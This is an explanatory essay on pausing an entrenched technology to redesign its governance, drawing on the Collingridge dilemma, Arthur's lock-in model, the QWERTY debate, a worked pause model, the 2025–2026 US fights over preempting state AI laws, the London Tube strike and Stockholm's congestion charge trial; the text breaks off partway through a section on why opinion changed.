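# Pausing a Dominant Technology to Redesign Its Governance

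## What it means to pause a technology in order to redesign its rules

On Sunday 4 November 1973, the Dutch government banned private driving to save oil during an Arab boycott, and the country's motorways emptied. Norton-Taylor reported in *Netherlands introduces car-free Sundays* (1973) that bicycle bells replaced car horns at a busy crossroads.

A pause is a deliberate halt to some use, construction, research or release of a technology, and it is intended to be temporary. Sometimes the people who impose it also intend to use the time to decide what role the technology should have afterwards. Such a pause has three parts. First, people may no longer do something they did before. Second, the restriction has an end, which is either a date or an exit condition, meaning a finding, rule or event that must be in place before the restriction is lifted. Third, somebody has a task to finish in the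 meantime, such as writing new rules, setting up an institution or building different infrastructure. The Dutch ban had no such task. It lasted ten Sundays, according to Delta's *IEA calls for car-free Sundays* (2022), and its purpose was to get through a shortage.

A moratorium is a pause formally declared by a government, court, funder or profession. In a slowdown, the activity continues at a deliberately reduced pace.

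### What stops

A pause can stop the use of a technology, as on the car-free Sundays. It can stop new construction, as when a county refuses permits for data centres while it writes planning rules for them. It can stop research, as when molecular biologists in 1974 put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they had agreed on precautions. It can also block the release of new products, as when European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s.

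Who is harmed by a pause depends largely on which activity stops. A halt to use immediately affects everyone who relies on the technology. A halt to construction leaves existing plants running, so it harms builders and the customers they would have served. A halt to research affects a fairly small group of specialists, who may be able to agree among themselves. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts risks from research among those that societies have managed best. A halt to release harms the developer, who has already paid for development, and would-be users, who may not know what they are missing.

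Stopping one of these activities usually does not stop the others. A company can hold back a finished product while it develops the successor, and an outsider who hears only the word "pause" will not know that development is continuing.

### Bans, groundings and freezes on regulation

On paper, a pause differs from a permanent ban because it is meant to end. The difference is less clear in practice, because a pause with an exit condition that nobody can meet works as a ban, and legislatures do repeal bans. Work towards meeting the condition is the useful evidence that a policy is a pause.

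Safety groundings are closer to this kind of pause. A regulator grounds an aircraft type until the manufacturer has fixed a faulty part, so there is a restriction, a condition for lifting it and a task to complete in the meantime. But the task is to repair the aircraft, which then returns to the same role under the same rules, without anyone having asked how much flying there should be.

In Washington in 2025, "moratorium" came to mean a pause on regulating AI, almost the reverse of a pause on the technology. Supporters in Congress proposed to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. They later reduced this to five years and limited it to states that sought federal broadband grants, as Lima-Strong recounts in *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (2025). Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the provision, according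 to a release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* (2025). On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill.

The trade association TechNet, which backed the proposal, argued that a pause in regulation would help Congress build a national framework, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* (2025). The proposal therefore had a restriction, an end point and a task, but it restricted lawmakers, while companies would have gone on building and selling. This matters because a technology keeps spreading while its rules are delayed, and whoever writes them later has more established interests to deal with.

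The industry reasonably replies that state laws accumulate too. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Some of the rules conflict. The association's president, Matt Schruers, told a panel in December 2026 that certain laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it, as Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

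Efforts to restrain state AI laws continued after the vote. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. A bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 would impose a three-year freeze on state laws governing how developers build AI systems. In return, it would require the largest developers to publish safety plans and submit to independent audits every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that a sunset clause would end both the freeze and those duties after three years unless Congress renewed them. In November one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a successor that would preserve stronger state laws. Congress had passed neither proposal by the start of December. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected even to the shorter freeze: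 "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at the panel that Keith covered.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Fiefia's complaint is about timing, and the standard account of timing in technology policy comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that control fails early and late for different reasons. The book's best-known sentence, quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), is "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow.

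Collingridge's own example was the car. In 1908 a government could have altered the design and use of cars with little trouble, but nobody could have predicted leaded petrol or smog. Decades later everybody could see the harms and hardly anybody could do much about them. Croy, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), lays the argument out in steps:

- Either people try to control a technology early, by predicting its consequences, or they try to control it later, by reacting to consequences as they unfold.
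- The early attempt fails because the predictions are unreliable.
- The late attempt fails because the technology has become rigid.
- So attempts at control fail either way.

A mature technology is hard to change because people also have to change the many other technologies that now rely on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts more weight on the interests of groups that form around a technology in use and resist controls that would cost them money or be inconvenient.

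Collingridge thought people could still control technology, even though he considered prediction futile. He advised them to make "corrigible" decisions, meaning ones whose mistakes can be found quickly and undone cheaply. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma but neglect his remedies, which include keeping several technical options alive, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, and managing entrenchment as it happens. Their list of his remedies does not include a temporary halt, though a halt could serve some of them.

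Croy sees a problem with the advice to keep technologies corrigible, meaning easy to change later. Corrigibility costs money, and early on nobody can say how much to spend on it. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution, they could not have decided how much a system for monitoring it was worth either. Croy responds that people can know something about a technology's effects before it is too late to act. For example, someone planning for electric cars in 1990 could forecast their effects far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car.

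The historical record is also evidence against the strict version of the dilemma, which is best read as a strong tendency. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that new machines often create familiar kinds of risk. Engineers already know, for example, what combustion gives off and where it goes. Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road and later cut their emissions. Civil aviation and nuclear power are harder to control because their worst accidents are rare and have tangled causes, but their operators run a limited number of closely watched systems and can build in several layers of protection. The article concedes that catching up late counts as success only where nature can absorb the damage without suddenly collapsing in the meantime.

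### Why a dominant technology is the harder case

A technology is dominant when people have built so many other arrangements around it that doing without it is difficult. ACOLA's *Locked into the car* (2018), an Australian study, lists roads, car parks and repair facilities among the things that grew up with mass car ownership and helped to lock it in. Even the Dutch ban let doctors, vets and tradesmen delivering food keep driving.

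A technology's dominance is different from what might be called its default role, which is the uses it has unless someone decides otherwise. By default, cars may drive down almost any city street, and children are not supposed to play there. Before cars arrived, children routinely played in the street. A town that closes its shopping streets to traffic changes the default on those streets, though its residents may still depend on cars for nearly everything else. Redesign usually aims for a change of this size. Governments seldom try to eliminate a technology that most people use daily, but they can decide where it is allowed, who may use it and what takes priority over it.

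The problems with a pause depend on how established the technology is. Early on, stopping causes little disruption, but many effects appear only once people use the technology, so a pause may also prevent rule-writers from getting the evidence they are waiting for. With a dominant technology, the main harms are usually well documented, and the difficulty is the control half of the dilemma. Every week of the pause disrupts people who have arranged their lives and businesses around the technology, and they vote, sue and lobby against it.

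Pausing a technology does little by itself to reduce people's dependence on it. When a driving ban ends, the suburbs and car parks are still there, unless someone has used the time to build an alternative or pass a law. The work done during a pause therefore matters a great deal when the pause comes late, after people have come to depend on the technology. Halts to new construction will probably be easier to sustain than halts to use, because they keep dependence from growing without taking away what people already have.

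### Maas's survey of restraint

In *Paths Untaken* (2022), written for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, the law and AI governance scholar Matthijs Maas gathers evidence that societies can hold back a useful technology, which some people doubt. He distinguishes delay, where a technology arrives later than it might have, from restraint, a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing it, or at least on deploying it.

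His delays have six sorts of cause, and several involve no decision about the technology at all:

- Nobody saw the opportunity. Weavers worked for five thousand years before the flying shuttle of 1733.
- The law was unclear. English investors left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.
- Tastes differed. Electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, then lost it as buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring.
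- A government decided. Maas cites the Tokugawa shogunate's restriction on firearms in Japan, which he puts at 250 years.
- Officials fought each other, which slowed India's nuclear weapons and the first Soviet intercontinental missiles.
- Earlier choices drew money elsewhere. Early funding and hardware favoured AI based on symbols and rules, and may have set neural networks back by decades.

The abandoned technologies are mostly weapons and large state projects. Governments dropped most of the 31 to 38 nuclear-weapons programmes they had started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust". Treaties ended the Vietnam-era weather-control programmes. Edward Teller's 10-gigaton bomb, designed to have 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, was never built. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early counterpart of the internet. In the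 early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA ended its ten-year effort to develop "machines that think".

Very few of these were pauses. The delays were mostly unplanned, and governments that abandoned a project usually did not set a condition for resuming it. More importantly, nearly all the abandoned technologies were ones that no one depended on yet. The survey is good evidence that people don't always build whatever they can, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a society can interrupt something it uses every day.

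Maas warns that the sample is skewed because people remember the dangerous weapons that were built and the arms-control talks that failed, while machines that were never built are barely recorded, if at all. In hindsight, observers also tend to assume that an abandoned technology never worked. That is sometimes true, but other technologies were abandoned because of infighting or diplomatic haggling, and a few because of genuine concern about the risks. He concludes that restraint has been more common than one would expect from national self-interest.

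That may well be so, but his method cannot show how common restraint is. He looked for cases of restraint and did not count the technologies that people tried and failed to stop, and he describes the essay as work in progress. The record of pauses is probably biased in a similar way, because people retell the stories of halts with celebrated endings and not those that came to nothing.

He is cautious about AI, too. States and firms have most easily held back on their own when developing a working product was a long, uncertain process with nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution owned the whole effort, or when the public disliked the idea. In August 2022, he judged these conditions absent or weaker for AI, and the condition of having nothing to sell applies even less now.

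### What to ask of each case

"Pause" covers many arrangements, which differ in what stopped, what continued alongside it, who had the power to impose the pause, and whether the same people could also redesign the rules. A town council, for example, can refuse a building permit but does not set national energy policy, so it may halt a project without being able to change the conditions that produced it.

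One test of a pause is whether anyone redesigned anything during it, rather than only discussing changes. Commissions and consultations are easy to start during a halt, and some end without producing a rule. The last test is what remained after the restriction ended, such as a statute, an agency with inspectors, a cycle path or a changed habit. If none of these outlasted the halt, the technology returned to its default role, and the people who bore the hardship of stopping gained only a delay.

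## How a technology becomes the default and what can shift it

People often keep using a technology because other people use it. A technology has what economists call increasing returns to adoption when each new user makes it cheaper or more useful for the next. Increasing returns can produce lock-in, where a technology stays in use even though an alternative would serve people better.

The economist Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island whose inhabitants have just got their first cars and do not mind which side of the road they drive on. At first they use both sides, but a chance event, such as a dog running into the road, might put one side far enough ahead that everybody else moves over to it. After that, individual drivers would not switch sides in return for a small payment.

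### Arthur's model

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily undo lock-in. The paper took six years and 14 rewrites to get into a journal, according to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that first issued it.

In his model, adopters arrive one at a time, in random order. Each chooses between two technologies, A and B, and keeps the one they chose. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but the payoff from a technology also rises with the number of people who already have it. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives a version with numbers. Before anyone has adopted either technology, people who like A get 10 from A and 8 from B, and people who like B get the reverse. Every ten adopters add 1 to a technology's payoff. The process then runs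 as follows:

- While neither technology leads by more than 20 adopters, people follow their own taste, and the lead wanders up and down like a running count of coin tosses.
- If A gets more than 20 ahead, its larger following outweighs the 2 points by which B's natural supporters prefer B, so they choose A as well.
- From then on every newcomer chooses A, and its lead only grows.

The difference between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses will sooner or later drift that far from zero, so one technology eventually takes all the new adopters. With these numbers, this happens after about 440 choices on average. Nobody can know beforehand which technology it will be.

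That outcome disappoints half the adopters, but neither technology is better for everyone. Arthur also considered a case where one is better for everyone in the long run. Suppose A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 for every ten people who adopt it, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first person picks A because it is worth more, and so does everyone after them, since B still has no users and is worth only 4. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if everyone had chosen it.

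By then a newcomer would need a subsidy of more than 15 to choose B, and the gap widens with every adoption. A smaller subsidy would have no effect, and a large one may drive out the leading technology. Arthur therefore thought governments should influence the choice at the outset if they had a clear favourite. The Collingridge dilemma makes this advice hard to follow, because nobody may know at the outset which technology to favour.

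Not every technology behaves like this. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as engineers use up the good dam sites, so other ways of generating electricity keep a share of the market. Two technologies can also coexist if the benefits of further adoption run out before either becomes dominant.

Arthur thought petrol cars might be a real case of lock-in. They gained a small lead over steam cars in America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better, and large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol. He suggested that steam might have been preferable if engineers had developed it as thoroughly, but he warned against taking such engineering claims on trust. Cowan (1990) describes a similar case in *Nuclear Power Reactors*: the light-water reactor, which the US Navy developed for submarines. By the time other designs were ready for civilian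 power stations, light water was too far ahead for them to catch up, although Cowan reports that it is considered inferior.

### The dispute over QWERTY

The typewriter keyboard is the most famous example of lock-in. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who spent six years improving a machine whose typebars jammed when struck in quick succession. Remington took over its manufacture in 1873. By 1880 Americans had probably bought only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival manufacturers were finding ways to eliminate the jamming. Some sold a more sensible keyboard, whose ten main-row letters could spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

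David's explanation is touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which its teachers first adapted to Remington's keyboard. Three conditions then worked together:

- A typist's memorised skill was useful only on a matching keyboard.
- Each office that bought a QWERTY machine gave typists a reason to learn QWERTY, and each trained typist gave offices a reason to buy one.
- Typists found it expensive to relearn, while manufacturers could rearrange the keys cheaply.

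So the manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David argued that the result was bad, citing the US Navy's wartime trials of a layout that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. The Navy had reported that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found almost no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's design. *Typing Errors*, which the two economists published in Reason in 1996, examines a Navy study of the two keyboards. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak keyboards went from 32 words a minute to 56, a gain of 75 per cent, while 18 who retrained on QWERTY gained 28 per cent. But the Navy compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the early tests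 by itself cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak was the Navy's leading expert on such studies, and a professor who later tested keyboards for the government reported that Dvorak had run the trial.

Puffert accepts much of this. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite give Dvorak an advantage of 2 to 6 per cent, and the design expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10 per cent. Neither figure seems to justify retraining everybody. But Puffert points out that the critics never addressed David's mechanism, the supply of typists whom outside schools had trained on QWERTY. The keyboard is therefore reasonable evidence that an early lead can settle a standard, though it does little to show that users are much worse off as a result.

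Liebowitz and Margolis also objected more generally that if people can see that another technology would be better, somebody can profit by helping them switch to it. Its owner, for example, might sell it below cost at first and raise the price once enough people had adopted it. An inferior technology should then survive only where switching would cost more than it gained, which they do not consider inefficient. Consistent with this, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case of people staying with an inferior product in their 2009 market experiments, as Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) recounts. However, a laboratory market cannot reproduce decades of training and construction.

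Britain's coal wagons are a better test than the keyboard, because keeping them was expensive. Collieries and other private owners held the small, badly braked wagons, and the law required railways to haul them or pay compensation. Puffert cites the historian Peter Scott's estimate that larger wagons under railway control would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. No railway could save much of this until most of the old wagons were gone. They stayed in use until the government nationalised the railways and the mines after the Second World War.

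The coal wagon example supports Liebowitz and Margolis in one respect, since the obstacle was the cost of switching. But much of that cost came from property rights, which the government could change. Stopping coal trains for a few months would not have changed the wagons or who owned them.

### A pause in a simple model

The following example is loosely based on Arthur's model and uses invented numbers. Adopters in his model choose permanently, but here they choose again from time to time, so a pause can affect their later choices.

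Let x be the share of people who use the default technology, D. Each of them gets a benefit of 10 + 20x, while each user of the alternative gets 14 + 20(1 − x). The alternative is the better technology, because everyone would get 34 if everyone used it, and only 30 if everyone used D. But people choosing today compare the benefits at the current x, so they prefer D whenever 10 + 20x is greater than 14 + 20(1 − x), which is when x is above 0.6.

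D's share, x, starts at 0.9. Each month a random 10 per cent of all users choose again, and during the pause they cannot choose D, so its share falls by a tenth of its current value every month.

| Months of pause | Share using D | D pays | Alternative pays | D pays after a charge of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 28.0 | 16.0 | 24.0 |
| 1 | 0.810 | 26.2 | 17.8 | 22.2 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 24.6 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
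| 3 | 0.656 | 23.1 | 20.9 | 19.1 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 17.8 |

If the pause ends after three months, D still benefits users more than the alternative. Everyone who chooses again returns to D, and it is back to 90 per cent of users within about a year. If the pause lasts four months, the alternative benefits users slightly more, and people keep moving to it after the pause ends.

Suppose the government adds a permanent charge of 4 on the use of D. People then prefer D only when x is above 0.7, so a three-month pause is enough. The charge alone would not have changed anyone's choice at the start, when D was 12 points ahead. It does not have to be permanent, because D's share drops below 0.6 a month after the pause ends, and the alternative can then keep its lead without it.

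After a short pause, people tend to return to the dominant technology, D, if nothing else changes. New rules shorten the pause needed, which matters because switching makes people worse off before it makes them better off. The first people to switch get a payoff of less than 18, down from 28, and the payoff for those who stay with D falls as others leave. It takes eleven months for users of the alternative to get more than D's users got at the start. For most of a year, opponents of the change can truthfully tell voters that things have got worse.

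Unlike the people in the example, real people look ahead. If they expect D to return in three months, manufacturers will not invest in the alternative and some users will wait. If they expect a lasting charge, some will switch before they have to. Announcing the permanent rules early could therefore cause some of the switching that the pause is meant to cause.

If a planner misjudges the alternative, a pause can also lock people into a worse technology. If the alternative's starting payoff were 6 instead of 14, an eight-month pause would permanently shift people to a technology that gives each of them a payoff of 26 when everyone uses it, 4 less than they would get from D.

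### What the model leaves out

In the example, D becomes less useful as soon as people stop using it. Cars would lose their advantage much more slowly, because roads and car parks outlast a pause and the alternative may need new railway lines or cycle paths.

In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich called the extreme case a "radical monopoly", in which a type of product, and not just one brand, takes over a need so completely that people lose the means of meeting it themselves. His example was Los Angeles, which cars had shaped so thoroughly that walking and cycling were hardly practical. In *Energy and Equity* (1974), he reckoned that a typical American man spent more than 1,600 hours a year on his car, including the hours he worked to pay for it, and travelled 7,500 miles, which comes to less than five miles an hour. The calculation is polemical, since it ignores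 where the miles took him. But the underlying point changes the model considerably, because if the spread of D makes the alternative worse, the people whom a pause forces off D may have nothing tolerable to move to.

Farming offers a smaller example. Some farmers control pests partly with predatory insects, but pesticides drifting from neighbouring fields kill these insects. Puffert, citing work by Robin Cowan and Philip Gunby, explains that farmers in an area must therefore either all stop spraying together or all continue. New pests, or pests that resist the chemicals, have sometimes broken this pattern.

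Physical structures can also settle an argument that people might otherwise have continued. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1986) gave the example of about two hundred low overpasses that Robert Moses, New York's chief builder of public works, built over Long Island's parkways. Some cleared only nine feet at the kerb, too low for the twelve-foot buses. Drawing on Moses's biographer, Winner wrote that the overpasses were meant to keep poor and black people, who relied on buses, away from places such as Jones Beach. They continued to block buses long after Moses lost power.

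The German sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed this in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999). Parkway rules already excluded buses and other commercial vehicles, and visitors could reach the beach by other roads. He argued that a structure's political effects come from the laws and authority around it rather than from its shape. His objection seriously weakens the bridge story as evidence of Moses's methods, but it does less to weaken the general claim that structures constrain later choices. A government that repealed the rule against buses would still have had to rebuild the bridges, which is far slower and more expensive than changing a rule. Redesign during a pause therefore has to address both the rules and the physical structures.

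The example also leaves out organised interests. The historian Thomas Hughes called the combined force of equipment, organisations and trained people "technological momentum". In his account, society shapes a young technical system more than the system shapes society, and the balance reverses as the system grows. His study of the German chemical industry, *Technological Momentum in History* (1969), followed engineers who had mastered high-pressure chemistry by making ammonia, looked for other uses for their skill, and turned to making petrol from coal. By the early 1930s their company, IG Farben, had invested so much in the process that it welcomed a price guarantee from the Nazi government. *Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) argues that fossil-fuel technologies and the institutions that govern them have grown up together, so each helps to keep the other in place.

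Hughes thought momentum could be overcome. In *Technological Momentum* (1994), he described how American carmakers moved to smaller and cleaner cars after 1970. Petrol prices rose, buyers turned to imports, and campaigners won laws on pollution and fuel economy that the manufacturers had opposed. These pressures affected several parts of the system at once. This suggests that pausing only one activity, such as sales, will have less effect than a pause that coincides with changes in prices and law.

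The example also gives every user of D the same payoff, but some real users could stop driving tomorrow with little trouble, while others would lose their jobs. An average can hide large transfers between people, as Winner showed with the mechanical tomato harvester. The machine saved Californian growers five to seven dollars a ton, but each one cost more than 50,000 dollars and suited only large farms. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Growers who had bought harvesters would have fought any pause in their use, and many of the people with most to gain from a pause had already left the industry.

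Finally, people may stop noticing the harms of a technology that everyone uses. The psychologist Ian Walker and two colleagues tested this for cars in *Motonormativity* (2023). They gave about 2,100 British adults one of two versions of each statement, which differed by only a word or two. Three-quarters agreed that people should not smoke in crowded areas where others have to breathe the fumes, but only 17 per cent agreed when the statement was about driving. Sixty-one per cent thought drivers must accept some risk of serious injury, while 31 per cent thought the same of people at work.

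Walker and his colleagues see this as a bias in favour of cars. Some of the gap could be reasonable, because driving, unlike smoking, gets people to work. That explanation is weaker for the question about injury, which compared driving with work itself. If people do excuse the harms of cars out of habit, a government proposing restrictions starts with less support than the harms alone would suggest.

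## What people learn when use is restricted for a while

People who have stopped noticing a technology's effects may notice them again if they go without it for a while. Langdon Winner suggested this in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) and called the practice "epistemological Luddism", after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Winner's version is "epistemological" because its purpose is knowledge. People disconnect from a technology for a week or a month to find out what it was doing, and they are free to reconnect afterwards.

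People can learn from an interruption which alternatives they have and what they cannot do without. The interruption can also change what they want, which is harder to explain.

### Going without for a week

Winner had each of his students pick a technology they relied on every day, give it up for a week and write down what happened, so that the class could discuss it. He thought anyone with a plan for rebuilding technological society should start with a small test like this.

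In *Epistemological Luddism* (2021), the German philosopher Nordmann replied to a lecture in which Winner returned to these themes. He agrees that existing technologies limit people's freedom more than new ones do. People argue about whether to accept or ban something new, but they take cars and power stations for granted. He adds that involving the public in decisions does not guarantee that anyone will learn anything. Something first has to make the familiar arrangement look questionable, and he thinks an imagined experiment or a side-by-side picture of two ways of life can do that.

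Imagination may loosen the belief that there is no other way to live, but a city cannot use it to find out how many people would cycle to work. The student exercise produces some evidence, though mostly about individuals. A student who gives up driving still faces roads full of other people's cars and a bus service designed for a town of drivers. She learns how hard it is to give up a locked-in technology on her own, but little about living in a place where most people have given it up. Students also choose what to give up, and will rarely choose something they cannot manage without.

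### The London Underground strike

A strike interrupts many people at once without their choosing it. On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike over ticket offices and redundancies closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) used the strike to test whether commuters had been taking their best route beforehand.

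Transport for London gave the three economists records of journeys between 19 January and 15 February. Most passengers paid with an Oyster card, and each card had its own number, so the economists could follow individuals. They selected 18,113 cards whose holders had travelled in the morning rush hour on every normal weekday and on at least one day of the strike. They then compared the change in affected commuters' behaviour with the change in unaffected commuters' behaviour. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that altered everybody's travel at the same time.

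It was hard to tell who had been affected, because the cards recorded where people entered and left the network but not where they changed trains. The economists therefore tried three definitions:

- **Changed journey.** A commuter counted as affected if they departed from their usual journey during the strike. Afterwards, affected commuters were 5.7 percentage points less likely than the others to make their old journey.
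- **Closed station.** A commuter counted as affected if the strike closed the station where they usually started or finished. The gap was only 0.9 points, partly because this definition misses people whose interchange station closed.
- **Changed travel time.** A commuter counted as affected if their journey took much more or much less time than usual. The gap was between 1.1 and 2.1 points.

The economists also looked at nearly 7,000 people who had made the same journey every working day before the strike. By 14 February, the share who had switched was between 1.2 and 5.4 percentage points higher among those the strike affected. The economists prefer the top of that range, and their magazine summary, *The upside of London Tube strikes* (2015), reports that about one commuter in 20 kept a new route. That may be too high, because it rests on a definition that includes people who changed their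 journey that week for another reason, such as working at a different office.

The Underground map helps to explain why people had not already found these routes. It is a diagram, and its distances bear little relation to real ones. Covent Garden and Leicester Square stations, for example, are only 260 metres apart. Affected commuters were generally more likely to switch if they lived or worked where the map was most distorted. Larcom and colleagues calculated that sticking to the old route would have been rational only if commuters found trying a new one for a day as unpleasant as losing £380. They concluded that people experiment too little.

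The strike added about 4.5 minutes to each affected commuter's journey while it lasted. Afterwards, affected commuters saved an average of about 20 seconds each way relative to the others, including those who did not switch routes. The economists assumed that one in 20 had found a better route and would use it for four years. On that assumption, those people needed to save at least 37 seconds a day to make up for the time lost during the strike, and the estimated savings were far larger.

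The four-year period is the weak point, since the data cover only six working days after the strike. The saving also looks a little too large, because if one commuter in 20 accounted for all of it, each of them cut nearly seven minutes from a journey that averaged 32. But the break-even figure is low enough that the conclusion would hold even if the savings were much smaller, provided that people kept to their new routes.

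"Repaid" here means that the winners gained enough to compensate the losers, although they did not compensate them. On these figures, 19 out of 20 affected commuters had two bad days and no benefit afterwards.

### The Stockholm trial

Londoners already preferred shorter journeys, and the strike gave them information about routes. In Stockholm, people changed their minds about whether they wanted a restriction.

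From 3 January to 31 July 2006, the city charged motorists for driving into or out of its centre. Drivers could still go where they liked if they paid, so the trial was closer to a slowdown than a halt. But it had an end date, and its purpose was to measure the effects of the charge so that residents could vote on keeping it.

In *The Stockholm congestion charges*, Eliasson (2014), a transport economist in Stockholm, describes the policy's unpromising start. Before the 2002 election, the city's Social Democratic mayor had promised not to introduce road tolls. The national Social Democrats then needed the Green party's support to govern, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of congestion charges in return. Opponents called for a referendum because they expected to win it. Politicians scheduled the vote for September 2006, after the trial, and Eliasson considers this timing crucial.

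The system worked as follows:

- Equipment at 18 points around the inner city identified each vehicle.
- Each crossing cost 10 to 20 kronor (about one to two euros), depending on the time of day, with a daily maximum of 60 kronor.
- The charge applied on weekdays from 6.30 in the morning to 6.30 in the evening.
- The bypass to the west of the centre stayed free, because neighbouring municipalities strongly opposed a charge there.

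The city had aimed to cut car traffic across this boundary by 10 to 15 per cent, and traffic fell by about 22 per cent. Delays on the main roads into and out of the centre dropped by a third in the morning rush hour and by half in the afternoon.

The trial also showed how much of the driving people could do without. Eliasson reports estimates that about 36,000 commuting trips moved to public transport, while only about 3,000 trips of any kind moved to the free bypass. Another 22,000 or so trips, for shopping, leisure and similar purposes, no longer crossed the boundary because people went elsewhere, travelled less often or combined errands. He warns that these changes are hard to separate from seasonal ones.

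Drivers noticed only a small part of the change in their own driving. Their answers to a survey in spring 2006 implied that they had cut their trips across the boundary by 5 to 10 per cent, but private car trips had fallen by about 30 per cent. One reason may be that about two-thirds of the drivers who crossed on any given day did so three days a week or less. Someone who used to drive into town twice a month may not think of stopping as a change of habit. Interviews with users are therefore a poor guide to how much they depend on a technology, both before and after a restriction.

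When the charge stopped, most of the traffic came back at once. Traffic stayed 5 to 10 per cent below its 2005 level for the next year, apparently because some people had formed new habits, although roadworks and faulty counters make that figure uncertain.

Opinion on Stockholm's congestion charge did not return to where it had been. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compares six surveys that asked people how they would vote on the charge. The table leaves out respondents who did not know how they would vote.

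| Survey | Stage | Would vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Trial agreed | 43% |
| 2005 | Shortly before the trial | 34% |
| April 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| December 2007 | Four months after the charge returned | 65% |
| 2010 | Permanent charge | 67% |
| 2011 | Permanent charge | 68% |

Different people answered each survey, and the 2007 and 2010 surveys covered only the city, where support was about three points higher than in the county. That difference is too small to affect the pattern.

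The Social Democrats were nervous until late in the trial, when a last poll showed 54 per cent in favour of the charge, according to Access Magazine (2016). In September, 53 per cent of the city's voters chose to keep it. Some neighbouring municipalities also held votes, and the combined ballots showed a majority against. But only municipalities with centre-right majorities and polls showing opposition to the charge held these extra votes, so the combined total is not a fair sample of the region either.

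The centre-right parties, which had campaigned against the charge, won the election held on the same day as the referendum and kept their promise to respect its result. The charge returned in August 2007, after the region and the national government had agreed to spend the revenue on a new motorway bypass. By 2013 the former opponents had agreed to raise the charge.

### Cities that voted first

Edinburgh and Greater Manchester held their votes on congestion charging before drivers there had paid a charge. Edinburgh's residents rejected a proposed scheme by about three to one in February 2005, and Greater Manchester's rejected theirs by almost four to one in December 2008. The campaign group Transport & Environment contrasted Stockholm with Edinburgh in *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*, published soon after Stockholm's referendum. The group's director added that opposition to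 London's charge, which began in 2003, had been strongest before it started.

Stockholm would probably have voted no as well in 2005, when only a third of residents supported the charge, so the trial likely changed the result. Still, these cities differed in other ways. Public transport already carried 60 to 65 per cent of motorised trips to and from central Stockholm, and the vote that counted there excluded the suburbs, whereas all of Greater Manchester took part.

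People who have lived with a congestion charge may still vote against it. Gothenburg, Sweden, introduced one in January 2013, and 57 per cent voted against it in an advisory referendum in September 2014. Politicians kept the charge anyway because it was helping to pay for a large package of transport projects.

### Why opinion changed

Eliasson's later comparison of surveys suggests that visible improvements in traffic played a smaller part in winning support for Stockholm's congestion charge than he and his colleagues first thought. *The Stockholm congestion charging trial 2006*, by Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues, had called the visible time savings pivotal. But belief that the charge reduced congestion rose only modestly in 2006, and by 2010 and 2011 it had fallen back to roughly its 2004 level, while support stayed high. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect, support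 more than tripled from its lowest point.

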